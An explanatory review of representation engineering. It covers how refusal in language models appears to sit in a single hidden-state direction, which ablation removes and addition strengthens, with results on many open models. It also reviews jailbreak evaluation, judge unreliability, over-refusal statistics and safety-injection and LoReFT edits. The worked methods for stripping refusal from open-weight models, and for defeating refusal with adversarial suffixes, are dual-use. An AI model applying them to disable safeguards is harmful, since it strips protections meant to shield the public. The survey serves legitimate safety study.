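# Editing a Language Model's Internal Representations to Align It or to Remove Its Safeguards

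## How behaviour can be changed through a model's hidden states

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To make each prediction, it computes many intermediate vectors, called hidden states, from the text it receives. Over the past few years, researchers have learned to change a model's behaviour by altering its hidden states, either while the model runs or through training that targets them. This field is called representation engineering. Much of the interest in it comes from safety, because an operation that strengthens a model's refusal of dangerous requests can, with small changes, remove it.

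### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each one. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. The vector the model computes for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation, and usually holds several thousand numbers.

In the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, a layer has two parts. An attention block gathers information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that treats each token separately, then does further work on the result. Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Each computes an output, and the model adds that output to what the vector already held:

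state after the layer = state before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and the usual reference is *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). At any layer, the stream equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components have added, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. This slightly simplified description leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector along the way. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token.

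Because each layer adds its output to the stream, a vector that someone adds at layer 10 is still present at layer 20 unless a later component writes its opposite. All the layers also write into one shared space, so a researcher can find a direction (here, a vector of length one) at one layer and study it across the whole stream, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) notes in passing.

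Editing hidden states depends on the model arranging its concepts in a usable order, and researchers work on the assumption that it does. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) describes this assumption as the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that high-level concepts correspond to directions, or small sets of directions, in the space of hidden states. The oldest evidence comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The survey finds much better support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts behave this way, than for the strong version, that all do. Models also seem to represent more concepts than the space has dimensions. Directions for different concepts then overlap, so an edit aimed at one concept can disturb another, which is a likely source of side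 effects.

### How safety training produces refusal

After pretraining on large amounts of text, a model continues whatever text it receives and has no settled habit of refusing requests. Developers then train it to refuse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the model towards the preferred ones. Direct preference optimisation uses the same kind of comparisons with a simpler training procedure, and a third variant has another AI system compare the answers. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) write in *HarmBench* that such training often gives a model a refusal mechanism, through which it identifies a request as harmful and declines it.

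A model can mistake harmless requests for harmful ones. In *XSTest*, Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) gave several models harmless questions containing alarming words, such as where to buy a can of coke. Meta's Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the questions and partly refused another 21.6%. Röttger and colleagues suspect that words like "killing" had appeared in the safety training almost only in dangerous contexts, so the model learned to react to the words themselves. They could not check this because Meta has not published the data.

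Whatever a model has learned about harmful requests can affect its answer only through the hidden states. A refusal therefore depends on some difference between the hidden states of requests the model declines and those of requests it answers, and someone editing the model can look for that difference.

### Prompt, weights and hidden states

The prompt is the easiest place to intervene. Many applications put a system prompt, a standing instruction from the operator, before the user's message. Röttger and colleagues tested a small model from the French company Mistral on 200 unsafe questions. It fully refused 23.5% of them without a system prompt and 87.5% with one that stressed safety, though with that prompt it still fully answered seven. The same prompt raised its full refusals of safe questions from 0.8% to 9.6%. Röttger and colleagues call system prompts a crude and inconsistent way to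 steer a model, which seems fair given these results, though the models date from 2023.

The second place is the weights, the learned numbers that stay fixed from one conversation to the next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, and full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weight matrices and trains an addition to them, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA addition trains 65,536. The developer can merge the addition into the original matrix after training, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

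Hidden states are the third place where a model's behaviour can be changed, and they exist only while the model is running. *ReFT* (2024) points out that the residual stream has no weights of its own for LoRA to modify. The paper defines an intervention by a function that maps an old hidden state to a new one, the tokens it applies to, and the layer where it acts. The function can be a fixed formula, or a developer can train it while keeping the model's weights frozen, an approach called representation fine-tuning (ReFT).

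The three approaches overlap. A prompt also changes hidden states, though indirectly. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) showed that some edits to hidden states have an exact equivalent in the weights, so a temporary intervention can be made permanent.

### Finding a direction, adding it and removing it

Researchers usually find a direction by taking the difference in means. They collect two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, run the model on both, average the hidden states for each set at the same layer and token position, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the averages in a toy model with three dimensions are (4, 5, 1) and (1, 1, 1). Their difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. Dividing by that length gives the direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0).

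The method captures every average difference between the two sets. If the harmful prompts are also longer or blunter, r will partly reflect those differences. Arditi and colleagues use the name "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allow that it might represent "harm", "danger" or no easily named concept.

Two operations use the direction. Activation addition, the basic form of activation steering, pushes a hidden state h along r by a chosen amount c:

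h′ = h + c r

Directional ablation removes whatever part of h already lies along r. The size of that part, the component, is the dot product r · h, and ablation subtracts it:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

If h = (2, 1, 3) and r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the component of h along r is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 3 = 2. Ablation subtracts 2r = (1.2, 1.6, 0) from h, while addition with c = 2.5 adds 2.5r = (1.5, 2, 0) to h.

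| Hidden state | Vector | Component along r | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 1, 3) | 2 | 3.74 |
| After ablation | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | 3.16 |
| After adding 2.5r | (3.5, 3, 3) | 4.5 | 5.50 |

The third coordinate stays at 3 throughout because r's third coordinate is 0. If r is a direction associated with refusal, the middle row represents a model that is less likely to refuse, and the bottom row one that is more likely to. The same direction can therefore be used to reduce or increase refusal, and Arditi and colleagues observed both effects in 13 open chat models.

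Unlike addition, ablation erases the differences between hidden states along r. For example, h has a component of 2 along r, and a second hidden state, (4, 2, 3), has a component of 4. Adding 2.5r raises these components to 4.5 and 6.5, so later layers can still distinguish the two states along r. Ablation sets both components to zero, whatever their original size, and doesn't require choosing a strength. Subtracting a fixed amount doesn't have the same effect, since subtracting 2.5r would leave components of −0.5 and 1.5.

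Addition also makes the vector longer, by 47% in this example. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe work that treats such changes of length as a defect of steering vectors, because a model's hidden states tend to keep a stable length for inputs with similar meanings. That work rotates the vectors instead. A weakness of ablation is that removing the component along r at one layer doesn't prevent a later layer from adding a component along r again, so the effect depends on how widely ablation is applied.

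### Who can make such edits

Someone who uses a chatbot through its website controls only the prompt. Changing hidden states requires access to the model's internals, which security researchers call white-box access. Three groups have it to some degree.

The developer has full access to the model and can edit it before release, while serving it, or both. A customer of a fine-tuning service has much less access. The customer sends training examples, the provider trains a copy of the model on them, and the customer uses that copy without seeing its weights. A steering service works similarly, except that the customer picks a vector, or a concept the provider already has a vector for, and sets its strength. The provider can screen the training examples or cap the steering strength, and with either service it can monitor the outputs and close the account.

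Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, can do everything to it that the developer could, and no one can recall the copy. The download does not include the separate filters that companies use to check the inputs and outputs of their hosted models. A system prompt with safety instructions offers no protection either, because the person running the model can leave it out.

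### Measuring whether a model is safe

Researchers judge an edit by several measures because an edit can easily score well on any one of them without being useful. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful test requests that it answers harmfully. The term comes from research on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a safeguard, but it also applies to models with edited internals. A model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the share of harmless requests declined. An edit can also reduce a model's output to nonsense, which contains no refusals but is useless. Researchers detect this with capability tests such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school-level arithmetic word problems.

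Four public test sets supply most of the requests. HarmBench holds 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 that involve an image, ranging from cybercrime to harassment. It defines the ASR as

ASR = (1/N) × the sum of c over N test cases

where c is 1 if a classifier finds that the model's output carries out the harmful behaviour and 0 if not. Mazeika and colleagues discovered that the length of the outputs alone could move the ASR by up to 30%, under the string-matching measures then in use. They fixed the length at 512 tokens, and later studies often do the same.

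*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) is smaller and pairs each of its 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a request to describe businesses that misused donations. XSTest tests for over-refusal more thoroughly, with 250 safe questions that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast.

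The fourth, StrongREJECT, has 313 forbidden questions and grew out of irritation with inflated claims. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 for a jailbreak that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The answers they got were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their scoring rule therefore asks for more than the absence of a refusal:

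score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 0 or 1. Specificity and convincingness are rated from 1 to 5, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer that does not refuse and is rated 2 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375.

### Why the scores can mislead

People seldom classify answers as refusals or compliance by hand when there are thousands of them. The simplest automated method searches for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot" and counts everything else as compliance. It mistakes some helpful answers for refusals and misses some real refusals. When Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-4 how to dispose of a dead hamster, keyword matching counted the helpful reply as a refusal because it opened with condolences. For the Mistral model with the safety prompt, the method found refusals on 67% of the unsafe questions, while human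 annotators found full refusals on 87.5% and partial ones on a further 9%.

On harmful requests, the second error, counting missed refusals and empty answers as successes, does more damage. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 answers to jailbreak prompts, and added 100 harmless examples from XSTest. Over all 300, keyword matching agreed with the correct labels 56% of the time, and it classed 64.2% of the harmless answers as successful jailbreaks. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Hmong, and the attack succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching but 2.7% of the time when a language model applied the StrongREJECT criteria. They read the selected answers from one of the three models and found that the main reason for this gap, in 31 of 50 cases,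 was that the model had only translated the request back into English.

A trained judge works better than keyword matching, but how much better depends on the judge. In the comparison by Chao and colleagues, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters matched the correct labels on 90.7% of the 300 answers, and the HarmBench classifier on 78.3%. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested that classifier and three much smaller general models on 596 answers with human labels. The classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. The small models were usually right when they flagged an answer, but they caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful ones. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer, without removing the harmful content, reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct flags.

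Errors of this size can distort a reported ASR. The true rate is the reported rate times the judge's precision (the share of its alarms that are right), divided by its recall (the share of harm it catches). With Gao's figures for the classifier, a reported ASR of 50% corresponds to a true rate of about 43%. For one of the small models, with precision 0.94 and recall 0.174, a reported 10% corresponds to about 54%. Gao did not tune the instructions to the small models, so better wording might have raised their recall.

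The worst result comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study with 6,642 human labels. Every answer in it came from a model under attack or under repeated direct questioning, and a StrongREJECT judge had already flagged every one as harmful. The human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. An unusually strict standard of harm can't explain the gap, since they counted an answer as harmful if the model tried to comply, even with wrong information. Selection explains part of the gap, because one of the attacks makes up to 10,000 attempts per request and keeps what the judge flags, including answers it flags by mistake. The study also doesn't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed, because nobody labelled the answers it hadn't flagged. Still, four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced subset. The contrast with the 90% agreement on JailbreakBench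 suggests that a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor predictor of its accuracy on unusual ones.

Repeated attempts can inflate the measured success rate even when the judge is accurate. If a model has a 1% chance of answering a request harmfully on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer in K attempts is 1 − 0.99^K, which reaches about 60% at K = 90. HarmBench uses a single answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token. Nguyen and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 50 plain harmful requests from a small Llama 2 model that had refused all of them in a single try. The StrongREJECT-style judge found at least one harmful answer for half the requests, while an informal check by hand gave about 42%.

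Edits to hidden states are hard to evaluate with any of these methods because a clumsy edit tends to damage the model's output. Garbled output contains no refusal, so keyword matching counts it as a successful attack, while a trained judge has to score text unlike anything in its training data. Arditi and colleagues therefore report two scores for each edited model, one for refusal phrases and one from a separate classifier for harmful content, and add capability tests. They use several measures of coherence because they consider each one flawed in some way.

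## A single direction that turns refusal on and off

A model's hidden states can differ between harmful and harmless requests without that difference affecting its answers. To test whether the difference causes refusals, Arditi and colleagues changed the hidden states' component along the direction, kept the request the same, and recorded whether the model still refused.

### The experiment on 13 models

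The models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the team computed the difference between its mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. This gave a candidate vector for every layer and token position. They used a second set of prompts to pick the vector whose ablation best suppressed refusal while barely changing the model's behaviour on harmless prompts, provided that adding the vector also caused refusal. The final test used new prompts: the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and 100 everyday instructions from Alpaca, a public collection.

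The unedited models refused nearly all the harmful requests and answered nearly all the harmless ones. Ablating the direction mostly stopped them from refusing. In Meta's Llama-3 8B, the share of answers to harmful requests that contained a refusal phrase fell from 95% to 1%, while the share that a separate classifier rated safe fell from 97% to 15%. At least 14% of the edited model's answers were therefore rated safe even though they contained no refusal phrase. Arditi and colleagues give examples of such answers from other edited models. A Gemma model asked for a tutorial on making a bomb described something close to a bath bomb, and a Llama-3 model asked to prove that the Earth is flat explained that it is roughly spherical.

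Adding the direction instead made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B declined on the grounds that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". The fact that it gave a reason fits the possibility that the direction represents something like "harm", which the model then acts on, rather than a stock apology.

### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean here

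Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is necessary for refusal, because the model stops refusing harmful requests once its hidden states have no component along it. They also conclude that the direction is sufficient, because adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

Both claims are weaker than logical necessity and sufficiency. After ablation, Llama-3 8B still used a refusal phrase in 1% of its answers, so the direction is necessary only for nearly all of its refusals. Sufficiency depends on the rest of the model, since later layers still have to turn the added component into a written refusal. Both claims also allow for other such directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes several that are geometrically distinct but have nearly identical effects on behaviour.

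Arditi and colleagues searched for a vector that could turn refusal both on and off, then confirmed on new prompts that it did. Their results show that such a vector exists in each of the 13 models, but not that every average difference between harmful and harmless requests would have the same effects. They describe their work as an existence proof and expect that others could find better ways to extract the direction.

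Another experiment links the direction to refusal in an unedited model. An adversarial suffix is seemingly meaningless text that makes a model comply with a harmful request when added to the end of it. The team tested one such suffix for Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests. The hidden states remained strongly aligned with the refusal direction when the requests ended in a random suffix of the same length, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. The eight attention heads that normally contribute most to the direction also shifted their attention from the request to the adversarial suffix. A prompt that stops refusal therefore seems to work partly by suppressing the same component that ablation removes, although the evidence comes from one suffix on one small model.

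### The effect of system prompts

In some models, the ablation's success depends on the system prompt. Arditi and colleagues built the ablation into the weights and tested the edited models on 159 HarmBench requests, with and without each model's default system prompt. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

| Model | Unedited, with system prompt | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without system prompt |
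|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

The Llama-2 and Qwen families evidently differ in how strongly they respond to system prompts in general, though the team did not explain why. Their default prompts also differ. Llama-2's includes lengthy instructions to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. But giving Llama-2's prompt to the edited Qwen models lowered the ASR only slightly, from 79.2% to 75.5% for Qwen 7B and from 84.3% to 78.0% for Qwen 14B. Across 12 different system prompts tested on the two 7B models, Llama-2's ASR averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen's averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

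The right-hand column matters most for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, since anyone who downloads them can omit the system prompt. The middle column is more useful for understanding the mechanism. With its system prompt, the edited Llama-2 70B carried out fewer than 5% of harmful requests, so it must have had a way to refuse that didn't depend on the ablated direction. The team had extracted that direction from requests without a system prompt, and refusals prompted by an explicit instruction may rely on different features of the hidden states.

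### What the models lost

Removing refusal did little damage to most of the models' other abilities. Arditi and colleagues ran six capability tests on all 13 edited models and found an average drop of less than 1%, leaving aside the truthfulness test described below. Llama-3 70B went from 79.9% to 79.8% on MMLU and from 91.2% to 90.8% on GSM8K. The main exceptions were Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K, and Yi 34B, which had smaller but statistically significant losses on two tests.

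On TruthfulQA, however, whose questions invite common misconceptions, all 13 models scored lower after the edit, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. Many of the questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, where a cautious model tends to correct the person asking. One is based on the premise that the government is hiding the truth about alien spacecraft. The unedited Llama-3 8B rejected that premise, but the edited version suggested reasons why a government might conceal such a thing, so the edit had weakened more than the refusal of dangerous requests.

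Subtracting the direction suppresses refusal about as well as ablating it, but has worse side effects. Arditi and colleagues measured cross-entropy loss, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, on each model's own replies to harmless prompts. For Llama-3 8B, the loss was 0.195 before any edit, 0.213 after ablation and 0.441 after subtraction. Subtraction pushes the states for harmless requests, which were already low along the direction, to values that rarely occur in the model, whereas ablation moves those states much less.

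Fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on harmful examples removed refusal at least as thoroughly as ablation did, with 8% of its answers safe after fine-tuning and 15% after ablation. Arditi and colleagues argue that their method only slightly lowers the barrier to misusing open-weight models, because fine-tuning was already possible.

### Strengthening the same direction

If removing the direction weakens a safeguard, reinforcing it might strengthen one. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, tried this with a method they call Rank-One Safety Injection. They find a safety direction s from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions, then change the model's weight matrices permanently. If a matrix receives an input t, the change is

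new output = old output + α (w · t) s

where α sets the strength and w is the average of the matrix's rows. Unlike the push from a steering vector, this one depends on the input. The product w · t equals the average coordinate of the old output, so for some inputs it could even be negative and point away from refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues reason that it adds a component towards refusal for an average input, and they rely on tests to confirm that the whole model becomes safer.

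They tested nine models with ordinary safety training. The table gives three percentages for each model, before and after the edit: the share of 550 harmful requests it refused, the share of 512 ordinary Alpaca instructions it answered, and its attack success rate (ASR) on the harmful part of WildJailbreak, a collection of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless instructions answered | WildJailbreak ASR |
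|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Gemma 2B | 98.4 → 99.8 | 99.4 → 99.0 | 42.3 → 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 99.5 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama-2 7B | 99.8 → 100.0 | 98.8 → 99.8 | 3.5 → 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
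| Llama-3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 98.9 → 100.0 | 100.0 → 99.4 | 81.2 → 43.9 |

Five of the nine models already refused more than 98% of the plain harmful requests and had little room to improve, so the jailbreak results are more informative. Qwen2.5 7B's ASR fell by 54 points, but more than a third of the attacks on it still worked.

Over-refusal increased most in the smallest models. The share of harmless instructions that Qwen2.5 0.5B failed to answer rose from 1.4% to 8.6%, while the increase never exceeded two percentage points in models with 3 billion parameters or more. These figures probably understate the problem. A push towards refusal should do the most harm to innocent requests that sound dangerous, like those in XSTest. The Alpaca instructions include few of these, since most are everyday tasks such as rewriting a sentence.

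Scores on knowledge and reasoning tests mostly moved by less than a point. The largest losses came on a reading test with yes-or-no questions, where four models dropped by between 2.2 and 4.4 points. On TruthfulQA, all nine models improved, by between 0.7 and 2.9 points. This is the reverse of what Arditi and colleagues saw after ablation, and three models appear in both studies:

| Model | TruthfulQA after ablation | TruthfulQA after safety injection |
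|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | −5.4 | +0.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | −3.7 | +1.9 |
| Yi 6B | −5.9 | +1.3 |

The two edits work differently, so the sizes of their effects aren't comparable, but the opposite signs suggest that the direction affects a model's caution about doubtful claims as well as its refusals.

Abu Shairah and colleagues also edited four Dolphin models, which their developers had trained to ignore safety restrictions. These models refused so rarely that the usual comparison gave no clear direction, so the team had to add a system prompt asking for refusals while extracting the direction. They removed the prompt before testing. After the edit, all four models refused more harmful requests. The refusal rate rose from 50.0% to 86.0% in the 3-billion-parameter model, for example, and from 65.8% to 100% in the 8-billion-parameter one. When the team extracted the direction without the system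 prompt, three of the four models refused less after the edit than before.

Safety injection restored the 8-billion-parameter Dolphin model's refusal of plainly worded requests but left it open to disguised ones. A family of role-playing jailbreak prompts known as DAN still succeeded against it 82.3% of the time, down from 90.3%. These results don't support Abu Shairah and colleagues' description of the model as fully realigned. Safety injection also offers no obvious protection against someone who has the weights and ablates the direction afterwards. The same group has proposed a separate fine-tuning defence against that attack.

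### Newer and larger models

Arditi and colleagues warned that their findings might not carry over to models they hadn't tested, especially larger ones. Later studies, all on open-weight models, have found the effect in most of the models tested, though it was often weaker.

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ablated a refusal direction in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 57.5% to zero in OLMo-3 and from 100% to zero in Qwen2.5, but only from 90.0% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1. Arditi and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 1% after ablation in the earlier Llama-3 8B. Reblitz-Richardson's edit covered a smaller part of the network, which may explain some of the difference. Llama-3.1's accuracy on 48 moral judgement scenarios also fell, from 75% to 60.4%. Ablating random directions left that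 accuracy at about 75%, so the loss was specific to the refusal direction.

Many recent large models are mixtures of experts, in which each layer has many smaller networks, called experts, instead of one MLP, and a router selects a few of them for each token. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Marbut, Wheeler and Olson, 2026) found that a single direction in the residual stream can still suppress refusal in these models, even though refusal could have depended on the router's choices instead. Steering three models against refusal, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, produced an ASR of 65% to 95% on JailbreakBench, even with system prompts that contained safety instructions. The judge put incoherent answers in a separate category, so garbled text did not inflate the ASR.

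Reasoning models raise a different difficulty because they write a chain of thought before answering and can decide whether to refuse at any point in it. An ordinary chat model has to start refusing with the first words of its answer. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied GPT-OSS-20B and three smaller reasoning models. When they fixed a particular chain of thought, the model's decision to refuse or comply varied much less from one answer to the next, which means the chain influences that decision.

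Ablation still reduced refusal in all four models. GPT-OSS-20B refused 93.4% of 487 harmful or borderline prompts before ablation and 3.5% after. Results varied more on 24 prompts that all four models had always refused. Ablating the more effective of two directions in each model gave average StrongREJECT scores on these prompts ranging from 0.56 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.89 for a small Llama-based model.

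The edit also harmed these models' performance more, typically lowering their scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests by 5 to 30% in relative terms. Yamaguchi and colleagues take this as a sign that the refusal direction partly overlaps with general abilities in reasoning models. The choice of tests may also have contributed, since a small disturbance has more chances to cause an error in a long chain of reasoning than in a multiple-choice answer.

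Reblitz-Richardson reached the opposite conclusion about GPT-OSS-20B. One direction turned 4% of the model's refusals into coherent answers, another turned none, and a third removed refusal in 88% of cases but made the output incoherent. Yamaguchi and colleagues had seen some of the same damage. After one of their two edits, 39.9% of the model's outputs never reached an answer, though the rest scored highly. No one has yet explained the disagreement. The positive results are stronger evidence, however, because they show that a working direction exists, and Reblitz-Richardson tested only some of the possible directions.

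In the largest test so far, Shi, Chen and Shen applied directional ablation to GLM-5.3-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 320 billion parameters (*How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?*, September 2026). The refusal rate fell by 41 to 89 percentage points across seven sets of harmful requests. The 41-point drop slightly understates the edit's effect, because the unedited model refused only 51% of the requests in that set. The edited model still refused most often on SimpleSafetyTests, where the rate fell from 100% to 48%, and on StrongREJECT, where it fell from 99% to 38%. Another language model judged which responses were refusals, and the rates don't measure how accurate or useful the answers were.

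A control by Shi and colleagues strengthens the causal claim. When they ablated a random direction at right angles to the refusal direction, the model still refused 98.7% of the StrongREJECT requests, compared with 99.3% with no edit. The drop in refusal therefore doesn't come from just disturbing the model, although one random direction is a small sample. They also found no significant change on four capability tests. However, their MMLU result is compatible with a loss of up to 3.7 points, and they ran the model at low reasoning effort, so the test might have missed the kind of damage that Yamaguchi and colleagues observed.

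The remaining refusals were concentrated in a few subjects. Among the StrongREJECT requests, the edited model still refused 62% of those about violence, 50% of those about sexual content and 48% of those about hate and harassment, but only 15% of those about illegal goods and services. Each of these groups has fewer than 30 requests, so the percentages are rough. In other models too, refusals can change on one subject and not on another. *Refusal Steering* (2025) reports that researchers removed or introduced refusals on politically sensitive topics in Qwen3-Next, which has 80 billion parameters, while the model kept its safeguards on harmful topics.

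One possible explanation is that the resistant subjects depend on directions of their own. Shi and colleagues looked for these by fitting between one and twelve directions to requests about violence, sexual content and hate, then removing them together. On 73 new requests of the same kinds, nearly all of which the unedited model had refused, refusal fell to between 20% and 47%. Removing more directions did not reliably reduce refusal further, and the edits that removed the most directions left more answers unfinished. They have not identified what causes the remaining refusals, and they have looked in only this one model.

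## Learned edits to hidden states: LoReFT and RefusalGuard

In directional ablation and activation addition, researchers compute a direction from averages and apply it with a fixed formula. Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) instead learns its edits from training examples, so it can teach a model a whole task as well as strengthen or weaken a single behaviour. But training on almost any task, even a harmless one, can weaken refusal as a side effect. RefusalGuard is a version of ReFT designed to prevent this.

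### From swapping hidden states to LoReFT

Each ReFT edit applies a trained function to the hidden states of chosen tokens at one layer. A ReFT method can combine many edits, as long as no two act on the same token at the same layer. In the experiments in *ReFT*, the edits covered a fixed number of tokens at the start and end of the prompt, so the extra computation did not grow with the prompt's length.

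The best-known form, LoReFT (low-rank linear subspace ReFT), grew out of an experiment called an interchange intervention. A researcher runs the model on two inputs and replaces a hidden state from the first run with the corresponding one from the second. Suppose the first prompt is about one cat and the second about several. If the model continues the first prompt with a plural verb after the swap, the swapped state must carry information about whether the subject is singular or plural.

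Swapping the whole state also moves everything else it contains. A more precise version swaps only the part that lies in a chosen subspace. Let h be the state from the first input and s the state from the second, and let R be a matrix whose k rows are directions at right angles to one another. Rh is then the list of h's k coordinates in the subspace. The intervention is

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh)

The bracket gives the difference between the two sets of coordinates, and Rᵀ turns that difference back into a full-length vector. For example, take the single direction r = (0.6, 0.8, 0), with h = (2, 1, 3) and s = (4, 2, 3). The coordinate along r is 2 for h and 4 for s, so the swap adds 2r to h. The result, (3.2, 2.6, 3), has the same coordinate as s along r and matches h in every direction perpendicular to r.

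A model in ordinary use has no second input to copy from. LoReFT therefore replaces Rs with values that it computes from h itself, using a matrix W and a list of k numbers b:

h′ = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Training adjusts R, W and b to make the desired output more probable, while the model's own weights stay frozen. Because the rows of R are orthogonal and have length one, the edit replaces the state's coordinates in the subspace with exactly Wh + b. The rest of the state doesn't change.

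### Ablation and addition as special cases

With one direction, R becomes r, W becomes a vector w, and b is a single number:

h′ = h + (w · h + b − r · h) r

If w and b are both zero, this reduces to h − (r · h) r, which is directional ablation. If w equals r, the two dot products cancel and leave h + b r, which is activation addition of size b. Other values of w and b give edits that neither operation can make. The table applies four of them to the same toy state, h = (2, 1, 3).

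| w | b | Edited state | New component along r | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 0 | (0.8, −0.6, 3) | 0 | Directional ablation |
| r | 2.5 | (3.5, 3, 3) | 4.5 | Activation addition |
| (0, 0, 0) | 2.5 | (2.3, 1.4, 3) | 2.5 | Same fixed value for every state |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | (2.6, 1.8, 3) | 3 | Value copied from the third coordinate |

The last row is the most interesting for safety. If r promotes refusal and the third coordinate represents a topic, the edit raises refusal on that topic and removes it elsewhere, which a fixed vector can't do.

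The equalities hold only at the layer and tokens where the edit acts, so a single rank-one edit doesn't reproduce an ablation applied across the whole network.

Letting the edit depend on the input also improves ordinary performance. *ReFT* compares several versions of the formula on four sets of arithmetic problems. For LLaMA 13B, an early Meta model, average accuracy was 39.5% with a learned constant shift, 47.4% with a learned fixed value, and 49.6% with full LoReFT. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the figures were 31.3%, 37.1% and 42.6%, in the same order. The two simpler versions had half as many trainable numbers as full LoReFT, which may account for part of the gap.

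### Size and performance

A LoReFT edit with k directions in a space of d dimensions has 2kd + k trainable numbers. For k = 8 and d = 4,096, that is 65,544, almost the same as a rank-8 LoRA addition to one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. LoReFT trains fewer numbers overall because a single edit can serve all the chosen tokens at a layer, whereas LoRA trains a separate addition for each weight matrix it changes, and every layer has several. Rank-8 edits at each of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers have about 2.1 million trainable numbers in total, or 0.031% of the model. LoRA trained 0.826% in the same comparison.

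*ReFT* reports that LoReFT needed 15 to 65 times fewer trainable parameters than LoRA across all its experiments. The 15-fold reduction was on RoBERTa, a small older model, and the 65-fold reduction was for a half-size version of LoReFT used to train Llama-2 7B to follow instructions.

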